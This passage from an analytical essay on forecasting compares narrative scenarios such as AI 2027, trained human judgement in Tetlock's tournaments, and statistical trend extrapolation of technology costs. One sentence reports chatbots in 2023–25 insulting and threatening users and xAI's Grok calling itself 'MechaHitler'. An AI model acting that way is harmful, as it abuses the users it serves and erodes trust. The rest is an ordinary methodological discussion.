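Kokotajlo and four co-authors published a more detailed narrative, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that speed up its own research. By March 2027 it has a "superhuman coder", and over the rest of the year its systems go from automating programming to superintelligence. The story then splits into two endings, which co-author Eli Lifland discusses in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). The story's main events lie less than three years from publication, so neither of Kokotajlo's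 narratives is a long-range forecast, and both test the method at ranges where it should be easier.

The authors graded their 2025 predictions themselves in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measurable quantity they estimated how fast reality had moved relative to the story, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI's valuation shows the idea. It stood at $300 billion when the story appeared, and the story had a leading company reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI got there in October, after about six months instead of two, which on those dates is about a third of the predicted pace. Other results were mixed:

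- On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the authors predicted a rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5 percent.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- Growth in computation was mostly on pace, although the authors think that no company had trained a model with substantially more computation than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. They are very unsure of this.
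- Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, in the authors' judgement. One exception was OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months over its rivals. The authors put the real lead among American companies at zero to two months.

The measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace when averaged by category. If each prediction counts equally, the mean is 75 percent and the median 84 percent. The authors prefer the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computation, and they care more about what AI systems can do with it.

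The authors published an unflattering number with a spreadsheet of the underlying estimates, which is better practice than most forecasters follow. But they also chose the predictions, the weights and the verdicts. For example, they had predicted no more incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023–24, when chatbots insulted and threatened users unprompted. xAI's Grok then called itself "MechaHitler", but because users had partly provoked it, the authors left open whether the prediction had failed.

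Outside checks provide less evidence. The forum post *Checking in on AI-2027* found reality only about a month behind, with essentially every prediction for August 2025 fulfilled by the end of September. That finding is hard to reconcile with the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which was still only 81 percent at the end of the year. The post also notes that these were the easiest predictions to verify. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* describes an unaffiliated project that gives each prediction one of six statuses and publishes the evidence for and against it. AI agents gather the evidence and a person approves each change. The project calibrates its verdicts partly against the authors' own grading, so its verdicts are not fully independent of theirs.

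*AI 2027* can also be roughly compared with people who forecast numbers without writing a story. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a joint analysis with the AI Futures Project and the website AI Digest, examines a survey of forecasts for 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, so they were too optimistic as well. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about a factor of two. *AI 2027* came closer on revenue, though for a single company. On this evidence the narrative did no worse than the survey, but neither comparison shows whether it beat a plain extension of past trends.

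### Revisions during 2026

The forecast dates got later during 2025. Then, in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep over all its human software engineers if it had to choose.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the grade in August to between 70 and 90 percent of the predicted pace. Some of the rise may come from a change in method, because the AI Futures Project had dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss. The update rated the story's early-2026 section, on the automation of coding, as very accurate, but called the mid-2026 section "more of a miss". In that section, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring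 computation a high priority, and the update found no sign of either. The largest numerical error concerned how much the public cares about AI. The story therefore did better on engineering than on political and social reactions, which narratives are supposed to predict better than curves do. One story is a small sample, but *What 2026 Looks Like* went wrong in a similar area.

In November 2026, the estimated speed-up of AI research moved ahead of the story in *AI 2027*, after being one of the measures that lagged behind it in February and August. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had spent 11 weeks investigating research at the AI company Anthropic. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*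 (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, this fits the estimate by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance by November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. The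 term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance below 50 percent, though not far below, and worries that some people are overreacting.

### How much of *AI 2027* is a narrative

The dates in *AI 2027* come largely from extrapolation. Its compute forecast has the world's stock of AI computation growing about 2.25-fold a year. *AI 2027* dates the superhuman coder by extending METR's measurements of the task horizon to a level judged sufficient, then adjusting for AI speeding up its own development. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which contributed to the timelines forecast, acknowledges that the model relied heavily on METR's measurements.

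Small changes in that trend therefore shift the timing of the whole narrative. Going from a task horizon of one hour to one working month, or 167 hours, takes about 7.4 doublings. That is 41 months at the authors' earlier rate of 5.5 months per doubling, but 30 months at the four-month rate they adopted in April 2026. The forecast's grade also depends on which curve is used for comparison. By the end of 2025, the horizon for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

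Forecasters need judgement where trends leave gaps. A disclaimer added in December 2025 to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) warns that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The contributors' overall medians for the superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033, so the story's date of March 2027 was earlier than any of their central estimates. They regarded 2027 as one of the most likely single years, which is compatible with a later median when long delays are possible.

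*AI 2027* is therefore a mixed case. Extrapolated trends and judgement supply most of its dates, while the narrative supplies the companies, governments and conflicts, so its record cannot show how accurate narrative forecasting is on its own. When its authors revised their dates in November 2026, they used several trend extrapolations and a simulation, and left the story unchanged. Since August they have also made their forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, which makes them projections in the sense used by climate scientists. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in 2026 for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown, according to The Indian Express. If companies do slow down and the milestones arrive late, the delay will not count against the authors' dates.

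## The case for trained judgement

Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ask people for probabilities rather than narratives, on questions precise enough to score, and they keep the scores. They hold that people who work this way can beat simple baselines, though their advantage shrinks the further ahead they forecast.

In this method, a forecaster starts from the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. She adjusts it for what is special about the case, and again as news arrives. Someone then pools her estimate with other people's. Suppose she is asked whether a country will declare itself a nuclear power within ten years. About 10 percent of the plausible candidates that Tetlock and colleagues studied did so, so 10 percent is a reasonable start. They suggest four questions for the adjustment. Does the country have an active weapons programme? Does it think its survival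 is threatened? Could alliances or treaties reassure it? Could sanctions, military strikes or economic help persuade it to stop? If the answers to the first two are yes and the answers to the last two are no, the estimate should rise well above 10 percent.

Pooling forecasts by averaging them never produces a larger squared error than the forecasters' average squared error. Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.187. Their average forecast, 0.6, has a squared error of 0.16. The difference of 0.027 is the variance of the three forecasts, which cannot be negative. Pooling therefore reduces error only when forecasters disagree. If all three say 0.4 because they read the same misleading article, their average is also 0.4 and has the same error.

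Tetlock and colleagues report that training improved accuracy in short-range tournaments by about 8 to 12 percent. Selecting the people with the best records, known as superforecasters, improved it by 25 to 40 percent. Whether such gains last over decades is much less certain.

### What *Expert Political Judgment* found

The tradition began with *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which Tetlock asked specialists for the probabilities of political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead, both inside and outside their own fields. Experts forecasting in their own fields struggled to do better than people from other fields. They also had trouble beating a rule that extended the base rate for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Tetlock also found that "foxes", who drew on many ideas, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one.

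Tetlock and colleagues reject the claim, made by some reviewers, that his book showed experts forecast no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Random guessing is much easier to beat than a base rate, so an expert can do worse than the base rate and still do much better than chance. Accuracy fell as the forecast range grew, at a rate that varied with the region, the period and the variable, but the book had no data beyond five years and so did not show that longer-range forecasting is futile.

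### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few people for longer-range predictions, and the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons. Another 34 took part in 1997, including 11 nuclear specialists and 9 specialists in borders and secession. Both groups estimated the probability that each listed country would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders by secession, force or negotiation.

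Both variables change slowly. After 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear questions had resolved "yes", as had 9 of the 40 border questions.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two baselines. "No change" gives every event a probability of zero, so its Brier score equals the share of events that happened. The base-rate rule gives every event the frequency that the researchers later observed. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, which makes the rule hard to beat. The average Brier scores were:

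| Question and forecast range | "No change" | Base-rate rule | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

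Across all ranges, the nuclear specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. The two groups were about equally well calibrated, but the specialists were better at telling likely cases from unlikely ones. They gave an average probability of 72 percent to countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9 percent to countries that did not. The others gave 52 and 13 percent. In 1997, one forecaster worried most about South Asia and North Korea, and wrote that North Korea was five to ten years away from going nuclear, which was consistent with its first bomb test nine years later.

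Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders, where the specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092. Errors on borders also grew 2.5 times as fast with the forecast range as errors on nuclear status. This was partly because borders changed more often, which hurt the baselines too, but the forecasters also lost much of their advantage. They scored about a third better than the base-rate rule at five years, but only about 12 percent better at 25 years. The nuclear specialists' score was still half the rule's at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb much better than political scientists understand what makes borders change.

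The forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little for longer periods. Those who gave 10 percent or more for the first five years mostly gave lower figures for later dates than a constant yearly risk would imply. The researchers suspect that these forecasters anchored on their first estimate.

The study has serious weaknesses, and its authors list most of them. The samples were small, and people classified themselves as experts. Participants answered quickly, taking about an hour for the nuclear questions. They could only give probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points, which is too coarse for rare events, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. The authors also concede that they asked easy questions about a calm period of history. The five nuclear "yes" answers concern only India, Pakistan and North Korea, so the specialists' success depends heavily on three countries.

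A single nuclear attack could also have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5 percent chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13 percent. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better on this question. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had happened by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others.

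The study refutes the claim that skilful forecasting 25 years ahead is impossible. It provides much weaker evidence about fast-changing technologies, because it tested only variables chosen for changing slowly.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated, ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had proposed a new generation of tournaments on threats to humanity's survival that would still hold people to account for short-term accuracy. In the XPT, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and existential risk in general worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

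The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts, so for distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This encourages effort, but it cannot detect a mistake that all the forecasters share.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability they assigned to what actually happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students:

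| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level Olympiad performance by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either a forecast of "no change" or a rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but none that it beat the trend rule. It explains that many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or slow variables whose trends continued, and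 that simple rules do well on such questions.

### Forecasts of computation against the outcome

The tournament also asked about the price of computing, the cost of the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of training methods. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar converted the answers into inputs for a model of when AI might transform the economy, and compared some of them with Epoch AI's estimates. Those estimates are a reasonable check but not official resolutions of the questions.

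| Quantity | Superforecasters' median, 2022 | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Operations bought per dollar | 7×10¹⁷ by the end of 2024 | 4.2×10¹⁸ in 2023 |
| Computing cost of the largest training run | $35 million by the end of 2024 | $60 million in 2023 |
| Time for that cost to double | 8.4 years, from 2024 to 2050 | About 7 months, since 2020 |
| Time to halve the computation needed for image recognition | 1.6 years, from 2024 to 2030 | 0.75 years, in past data |

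The experts were closer on cost. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives their median for 2024 as $60 million. That equals Epoch's figure for 2023, so it was too low unless costs stopped growing. At the 3.5-fold annual growth that Epoch reports, the cost in 2024 would be $210 million. The experts had begun with much higher forecasts for 2030 than the superforecasters, but discussion persuaded them to lower those forecasts, which moved them away from the trend.

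The superforecasters' numbers also imply a forecast of training compute. Between 2024 and 2050, the cost of the largest training run would rise about 8.5-fold, to $300 million, and the number of operations a dollar buys would rise about 81-fold. The largest run in 2050 would therefore use about 700 times as much computation as the largest in 2024. At the fivefold annual growth Epoch has measured since 2020, that increase would take about four years.

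Companies would run out of money long before 2050 if fivefold growth continued, so the superforecasters were right that the trend must break. They were wrong to expect the break almost at once. They also left little room for error, since even their 95th-percentile forecast for the cost of the largest run in 2030 was only about $250 million.

### Did they discount steep trends?

The teams' written reasons suggest that they stayed too close to their first number when forecasting spending, as people seem to have done on the nuclear questions. Teams with low forecasts mostly took a current cost and applied a modest multiplier. Hadshar quotes one team saying that training costs had been stuck at about $10 million for several years. Others expected cost-cutting at technology companies, a shortage of training data, or an end to spending by researchers who were "showing off". Later sections cover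 the more general tendency to underestimate exponential growth.

The forecasters had good reason to be cautious, however. In 2018, OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling about every 3.4 months. One team noted that, on that trend, the largest experiment in 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Simply extending the curve would have given an estimate at least 40 times too high. But Hadshar reports that later analysis, with more data, put the doubling time at about six months. The better response to the failed forecast was to lower the estimated growth rate rather than assume that growth had nearly stopped.

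The superforecasters must have started from the wrong level on prices, because discounting cannot explain most of their miss. Epoch's estimate of price-performance for 2023 was already six times their median for the end of 2024. Even at the recent growth rate of 49 percent a year, a sixfold gain takes about four and a half years. Hadshar found that some had used outdated data and, without realising it, forecast future prices above current ones. Differences in how the two sides counted may also account for part of the gap.

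The superforecasters also had incomplete data on training costs. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, and Epoch later estimated that the training cost about $50 million. A run that cost more than the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 had therefore probably taken place before they finished forecasting, and they had no way of knowing its cost.

Of the steep trends, the forecasters followed their data most closely on training efficiency. The computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 1.3 years. Their median forecast of 1.6 years was only slightly slower, even though Hadshar quotes one team warning that such rates usually "revert to the mean". Most of the gap between their forecast and Epoch's faster estimate of 0.75 years came from their older data, not from discounting the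 trend. These forecasters could extend a steep trend when they had a clear series.

This explanation fits climate technology less well, because the same people expected too much of it. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the outcome as 0.01 million. A general reluctance to forecast rapid change would have led both groups to expect too little. They may have trusted ambitious plans for climate projects more than the measured growth of AI, although the results alone cannot establish that.

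Discounting therefore explains the forecasts of future spending well, but at best it only partly explains the other misses. Old data also mattered, and pooling could not correct for it because many forecasters relied on the same data.

### From short-range scores to long-range trust

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved short-range questions and the risks they saw for humanity by 2100. If the accurate forecasters had shared a view of the distant future, that would have been a reason to take it seriously, but they disagreed about the long run as much as the poor forecasters did.

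Some of the long-range answers were also inconsistent. In one part of a survey at the end of the tournament, the experts gave a median probability of 16 percent that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070. In another part, as Hadshar points out, they gave 10 percent by 2100, although an event cannot be more likely to happen by the earlier date. In the 25-year study, the nuclear specialists had been both more accurate and more consistent in how they added up risk over time, so this inconsistency is a poor sign for the accuracy of the long-range answers.

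The Forecasting Research Institute has also developed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts on AI progress. Its results could show whether experts whose forecasts miss go on to correct the growth rates they assumed or only the starting points. The 2022 tournament could not test this because participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

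The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

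## The case for extending measured trends

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, even the forecasters' median did not clearly beat a rule that extended the current trend. Anyone can also apply such a rule to old data thousands of times and measure how far it usually misses, so its forecasts can come with a tested margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies.

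### Coal, nuclear power and solar modules

Farmer and Lafond start with three sources of electricity. Over about 150 years, the inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three, with no long-term trend. Nuclear power and solar cells came into use in the late 1950s. The cost of American nuclear electricity then rose by a factor of two or three. The price of solar modules (the panels without the wiring, land and installation) fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars, a factor of about 2,330. From 1980 on, it fell by about 10 percent a year.

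A planner in 1960 could have told a plausible story in which either new technology became cheap. Experts underestimated American nuclear costs by about a factor of three for several decades, so the Northwest's cost overruns were not unusual.

These trends might not continue, since coal could become cheap and solar modules could become expensive again. To address this doubt, Farmer and Lafond measured how far such trends have departed from their past course.

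### A random walk with drift

In its general form, Moore's law holds that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, at a rate that differs between technologies. Farmer and Lafond use the natural logarithm of cost, in which a change of −0.10 is a fall of about 10 percent. If *y* is the log cost in year *t*, their model is:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *μ* is the drift, the average yearly change, and *n* is a random shock that averages zero and has a standard deviation of *K*. For solar modules the drift was −0.10 and *K* was 0.15. An upward shock of one standard deviation would therefore turn the usual 10 percent fall into a rise of about 5 percent. Statisticians call this model a geometric random walk with drift.

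The more common method fits a straight line through all past log costs and treats each year's distance from the line as temporary. Suppose a silicon shortage pushes the price of modules 20 percent above the line. A forecaster using the line expects the price to return to it next year. In the random walk, shocks are permanent and accumulate, so a forecaster using it starts from today's high price and applies the usual 10 percent fall. Every later forecast is then also 20 percent higher.

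An earlier forecast of the cost of solar electricity shows this difference. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* fitted a line to data up to 2009, when costs had been rising for several years because materials had become more expensive. Its forecast therefore began with a sharp one-year drop back to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk was more accurate on average, especially at short ranges.

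### How the error grows

To forecast *τ* years ahead, a forecaster takes today's log cost and adds *τ* times the estimated drift, which is the average of the last *m* yearly changes. Her forecast can miss for two reasons:

- New shocks will occur. Each has variance *K*², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so *τ* years of them contribute *K*²*τ*.
- Her estimate of the drift is slightly wrong. An average of *m* past changes has an error with variance *K*²/*m*. She multiplies that error by *τ*, which multiplies its variance by *τ*² and contributes *K*²*τ*²/*m*.

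The variance of the forecast error is therefore *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*). The first term comes from new shocks and the second from error in the estimated drift. The first is larger at short ranges, and the two are equal when *τ* equals *m*, that is, when the forecaster looks as far ahead as her data go back. A longer record improves her estimate of the drift but does not reduce future shocks.

Farmer and Lafond's solar record contains 33 yearly changes. For a ten-year forecast, the variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/33), or about 0.293. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.54, or a factor of 1.7 in price. The central forecast is that modules will cost 37 percent of today's price, with about a two-thirds chance that they will cost between 21 and 63 percent. With only five yearly changes to estimate the drift, the standard error would be 0.82, a factor of 2.3.

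The forecaster must also estimate *K* from the same data. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by multiplying the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated *K*², by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). This doubles the figure with five yearly changes but adds only 7 percent with 33.

In practice, shocks are often correlated from one year to the next, so they cancel out less. A silicon shortage may last two years, for example, and a good year for manufacturers may lead to another. Two independent shocks have a combined variance of 2*K*², but a correlation of 0.45 between neighbouring years raises it to 2.9*K*². The version of the model that Farmer and Lafond used for their solar forecast implies this correlation, which raises the ten-year standard error from 0.54 to 0.73 and the factor from 1.7 to 2.1.

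With these wider margins, they calculated about a 5 percent chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The central forecast was a fall of 1.7 in log cost over those 17 years, with a standard error of about 1.03. An unchanged cost would be about 1.65 standard errors above that forecast, and the chance of a cost at least that far above it is about 5 percent.

### The test on 53 technologies

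Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, household goods and food, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each past year, they used only the previous six years of data to forecast the cost in every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

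The technologies differed greatly in volatility. *K* was about 0.02 for American milk and 0.83 for DNA sequencing, so an error that would be enormous for milk would be ordinary for sequencing. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's estimated *K* so that they could pool the results.

Squared errors grew with the forecast range much as the formula implies, but the version with independent shocks gave squared errors about half as large as those observed. The version with correlated shocks matched the errors well from three to 20 years ahead. At one and two years, the observed errors were somewhat larger than predicted, but chance could explain the difference. Errors also shrank as forecasts used longer records, up to 16 yearly changes. Older data would have been less useful if drifts had been changing quickly.

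The records include several trend breaks, which Farmer and Lafond left in, so their error bars allow for breaks of that size and frequency. A break larger than any in the records could still cause a much larger error.

Farmer and Lafond weakened the test by choosing the strength of the correlation so that the model would match the observed errors. The overall width of the error bars therefore comes partly from the forecasts used to check them. Estimates from the individual records also pointed to a weaker correlation. It is more impressive that a single adjustment fitted nearly all of the 20 ranges.

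The choice of technologies also gave the method an advantage. Farmer and Lafond used the full records to decide which technologies were improving, but a forecaster in the past could not have known which improvements would last. Crude oil and nuclear electricity were among the 13 technologies they dropped. The published error bars are therefore based on technologies that turned out to get cheaper.

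The evidence is also weaker at long ranges. Many of the records have only 15 or 20 data points, so forecasts near the 20-year limit come from only a few technologies. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast.

Prices are also hard to compare over time because many products change as they get cheaper. A television set from 1970 had a better picture than one from 1950, so a price series that ignores picture quality understates the progress. Farmer and Lafond expect that cleaner data would make the forecasts more accurate. They also call it a bold assumption that every technology follows the same kind of random process, and they offer their method as a benchmark for others to beat.

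Technologies that improve quickly are also harder to forecast, so their forecasts need wider error bars. On average, *K* was about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly fall in log cost. *K* is typically about 0.1 when log cost falls by 0.1 a year, and about 0.4 when it falls by 0.5 a year. Farmer and Lafond had no firm explanation for this pattern.

Few studies of trend extrapolation test their forecasts on data not used to fit the trend. For *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) read 327 articles in full, and only 25 met their standards, which included such a test and clear reporting of methods and data.

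### Wright's law

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that aeroplanes became cheaper to build as manufacturers built more of them. According to Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, reduces unit cost by a constant percentage. Unit cost is proportional to *X*^−*b*, where *X* is cumulative production. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) put *b* at 0.38 for solar modules. Since 2^−0.38 is about 0.77, each doubling made modules about 23 percent cheaper.

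If cumulative production grows at a constant rate, Wright's law gives the same forecast as Moore's law. The logarithm of cumulative solar production grew by about 0.318 a year. Multiplying that by the Wright's law exponent of 0.38 gives a yearly fall in log cost of 0.121, the same rate Lafond and colleagues measured directly from prices.

They tested both laws on 51 technologies, nearly all of them from Farmer and Lafond's collection. They gave Wright's law a large advantage by assuming the forecaster knew future production exactly. Its errors were still only slightly smaller than those of Moore's law, and the errors usually went in the same direction. The two laws are hard to tell apart because cumulative production grows smoothly, much like a steady exponential trend. Production may jump or slump in a single year, but that year adds little to a total built up over decades. A real forecaster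 would also have to forecast production, which would introduce further error.

The laws do have different implications for policy. Under Wright's law, ten years of solar growth at the historical rate would reduce the price of modules to about 30 percent of its starting level. If a government cut that growth rate in half, the price would fall only to about 55 percent. A forecaster using Moore's law would predict 30 percent in both cases.

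To rely on Wright's law for policy, a government must assume that production lowers costs, but the correlation between them might arise partly because lower prices increase sales. Wartime production offers a better test, because governments order weapons to fight a war and not because weapons have become cheap. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) cites a study of the Second World War which found that higher demand did reduce prices, and that Wright's law and a simple exponential trend predicted about equally well. If production lowers costs, Wright's law is less exposed to Lucas's objection than a plain time trend, because a forecaster can account for a new subsidy's effect on production.

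The slope also depends on the period a forecaster chooses. *Probabilistic Techno-Economic Assessment of Medium-Scale Photoelectrochemical Fuel Generation Plants* gives the cost reduction per doubling for silicon modules as 25 percent over 40 years but 32 percent from 2006 to 2020. After five more doublings, modules would cost 24 percent of their starting price at the slower rate and 15 percent at the faster one. For a new technology, forecasters must also decide which production to count. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water. It finds that forecasts with the same cost reduction per doubling can still differ materially, depending on how far experience in one region or with one design lowers costs elsewhere.

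### Experts against statistical models

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2021) compared statistical forecasts of technology costs with those of experts. The researchers found six technologies with both old expert forecasts and observed costs. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists them as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser.

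The experts had given ranges as well as central estimates in structured surveys. Meng and colleagues produced the statistical forecasts with four methods based on Moore's law or Wright's law, restricting each to data available at the time of the forecast. They compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecasts' starting dates.

The statistical methods' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The statistical medians were also closer to the average observed cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a release from CMCC, a co-author's research institute. Fye and colleagues likewise found quantitative methods more accurate across a wider range of technology forecasts.

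However, experts and models were both too pessimistic about progress, and their median forecasts were higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that climate policies, together with social and market forces, had changed the whole energy sector. Extending past rates cannot predict such an acceleration, but an expert might have predicted it, because experts could have known about the new policies before they affected the cost data.

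The comparison covers only six technologies and barely reaches the ten-year range. The same policies influenced several of the technologies, so it amounts to fewer than six independent tests. The researchers warn against concluding that models do better in most cases. Their results also do not show that trend extrapolation is generally too cautious, because Farmer and Lafond found the opposite error at ranges beyond 11 years. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the technologies and the period.

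The two methods differed most clearly in their confidence. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. A planner who trusts a narrow range because it looks more informative will be unprepared when the cost falls outside it.

### Solar and wind since then

Experts have continued to underestimate progress in wind power. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that costs fell much faster between 2015 and 2020 than experts had predicted in 2015. When experts were surveyed again in 2020, their cost forecasts for 2050 were 50 percent lower than before. They had updated their starting point but still expected costs to fall by only 37 to 49 percent over the next 30 years, or roughly 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year.

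*Clean technology cost projections* notes that many forecasts used in energy models remain too pessimistic, particularly for solar power and batteries. According to *The momentum of the solar energy transition*, this may be partly because modellers relied on outdated data, left out Wright's law, and imposed minimum costs and limits on how much solar capacity could be built. Forecasters may also worry about their reputations. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80 percent fall in costs in ten years, even though solar costs have fallen by that much.

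Assuming a minimum cost is sometimes justified, though. Gambhir (2021) warns that material shortages or physical limits on efficiency could stop costs from falling as they have in the past. In early 2021 solar prices rose slightly because polysilicon, the main raw material for most panels, had become much more expensive. In Farmer and Lafond's model, such a rise is an ordinary shock, but a physical limit would be a trend break that would be hard to predict from past module prices.

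A forecaster can sometimes see where a cost will stop falling by splitting it into parts. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, published in November 2026, does this for wind and solar power. Wind turbines have been getting cheaper, but the rest of a wind project has not, so the paper projects that the cost of wind electricity will level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. Its forecast for 2050 is $43. For solar power, where the other costs have also been falling, it forecasts a median of about $8. A forecaster who extended the decline in wind power's total cost at a constant percentage rate would miss the levelling off.

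Farmer and Lafond make a similar argument about coal-fired electricity. Fuel accounts for about 40 percent of its cost, and the price of coal has no downward trend. Unless plants burned less coal per unit of electricity, the cost could fall by only 60 percent even if everything else became free.

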